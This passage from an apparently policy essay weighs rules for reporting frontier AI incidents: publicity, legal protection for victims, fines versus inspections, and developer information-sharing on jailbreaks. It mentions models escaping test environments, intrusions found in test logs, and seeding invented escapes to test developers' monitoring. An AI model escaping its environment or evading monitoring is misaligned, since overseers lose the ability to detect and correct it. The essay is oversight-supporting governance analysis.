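Voluntary disclosures make subtraction even easier. If the summary lists five escapes from test environments and companies have announced four, readers know that one is undisclosed and may suspect every developer that has said nothing.

Removing names from individual reports has the same weakness, because details of a model and its test may identify its maker. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to anonymise and aggregate their reports. That could work for minor events but would offer little protection in the few cases people most want to read about.

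For serious incidents, a better rule would be for the authority to publish a short account, perhaps after six months, that names the developer and omits details that would help an attacker. Developers could fairly object that publicity gives them a reason not to report. But published incident totals would reveal many of their identities anyway, and readers who guess wrong may harm a company that did nothing wrong. The authority could wait longer if publication would endanger an investigation or reveal an unfixed weakness.

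### Protections when someone else is hurt

Protecting a report is easiest to justify when the organisation that files it is a victim. But if a developer's model damages a hospital's records, the hospital may need the developer's report to prove what happened, and an evidence rule like CIRCIA's would keep that report out of court.

Supporters of strong protection often look to aviation. Ansari relays Chatzipanagiotis's argument, drawn from that industry, that lawmakers should separate reporting from liability and that independent investigators should examine the causes. This is close to what Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, calls a just culture, in which people feel safe reporting problems to those who can fix them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends this approach but also describes its limits. Boeing's culture allowed unsafe design choices, even though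 the company belonged to an industry known for taking safety seriously.

Aviation's example supports giving developers less protection than they might want. NASA's reporting system protects individual pilots but does not cover accidents or crimes. Similarly, an AI law could fully protect an engineer who honestly reports a near miss but give less protection to a company whose model has injured someone.

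A company's lawyers may object that nobody knows on the first day whether anyone has been hurt, so they would write every notice as if it could be used in court. The law could bar the use of the first notice as evidence in every case, while requiring the developer to preserve its logs and give them to any victim who sues. The developer could then describe its early suspicions freely, and victims could still get the facts. OpenAI has already endorsed promptly notifying organisations whose systems a model breaks into, which would also tell victims that there are logs to request.

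### Fines and inspections

Reporting an incident may cost a frontier developer far more than the fine for not reporting it. Suppose a company fears that a report will delay a new model by two weeks and cost it $20 million a day, or $280 million in total. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not change its decision, even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of $300 million, or 3% of a $10 billion turnover, would make reporting the cheaper choice only if the chance of being caught exceeded 93%.

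An agency could inspect all six frontier AI developers every year, which would be impossible with 316,000 organisations. Reading a random sample of logs would probably miss rare incidents, however. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,000 test logs, so an inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have had only about a 2% chance of finding one. It would be more effective to add invented escapes to a developer's logs and check whether its monitoring detects them. This would also address the problem that fines for unreported incidents can fall on companies that did not know the incidents had happened.

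Each inspection gives more people access to valuable secrets, which raises the risk of a leak. Developers could reduce that risk by letting inspectors work on company premises but not take copies away.

### Warnings between developers

An AI agency could warn every frontier developer with a few phone calls. Even one warning can be valuable, as Anthropic's discoveries after OpenAI's disclosure show.

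Developers already have a private channel. In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share three kinds of information, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking, weapons development and acting autonomously.

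Sharing began among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

After a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used shared information to improve their security, but it described no specific case. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found the details of how companies used the agreement unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies.

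The free-rider problem should be milder among six companies that know each other than among thousands of utilities. But the agreement is voluntary and excludes governments and non-member developers. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to include governments.

It also recommends that lawmakers not let participation in a sharing group trigger a duty to report, since members would then share less. The two-stage rule is consistent with this recommendation because its triggers are events at the developer, regardless of what the developer tells its competitors.

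Private sharing cannot replace an authority that can warn victims and other governments. That authority needs staff who understand the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting to a state agency with limited powers creates the burdens of reporting without most of the benefit. They would share the information with federal officials and close allies. Many governments may not be ready to receive such reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

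### Verdicts

| Choice | Lesson from cybersecurity | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use facts the reporter learns early | Yes, but drop any test of motive or proven harm |
| Near misses | Leave most reports voluntary | No, if a developer's control has failed; yes, if the control worked |
| Deadline | Send a short notice first and a fuller report later | Yes, with an equally early notice to any victim |
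| Content | Combine fixed questions with free text | With changes: add model version, tools and permissions, and preserve full logs |
| Supply chain | The supplier explains the cause and customers report the harm | Yes, except for models that anyone can download |
| Publicity | Keep reports confidential and publish anonymous totals | Confidentiality holds at first; anonymous totals fail |
| Legal protection | Shield the report and leave the facts open to use | With changes: protect the first notice fully, but give victims access to logs |
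| Penalties | Make silence cost more than reporting | Yes, but rely more on inspections than on fines |
| Feedback | Warn others quickly and specifically | Yes, and more easily, if the authority has expert staff |
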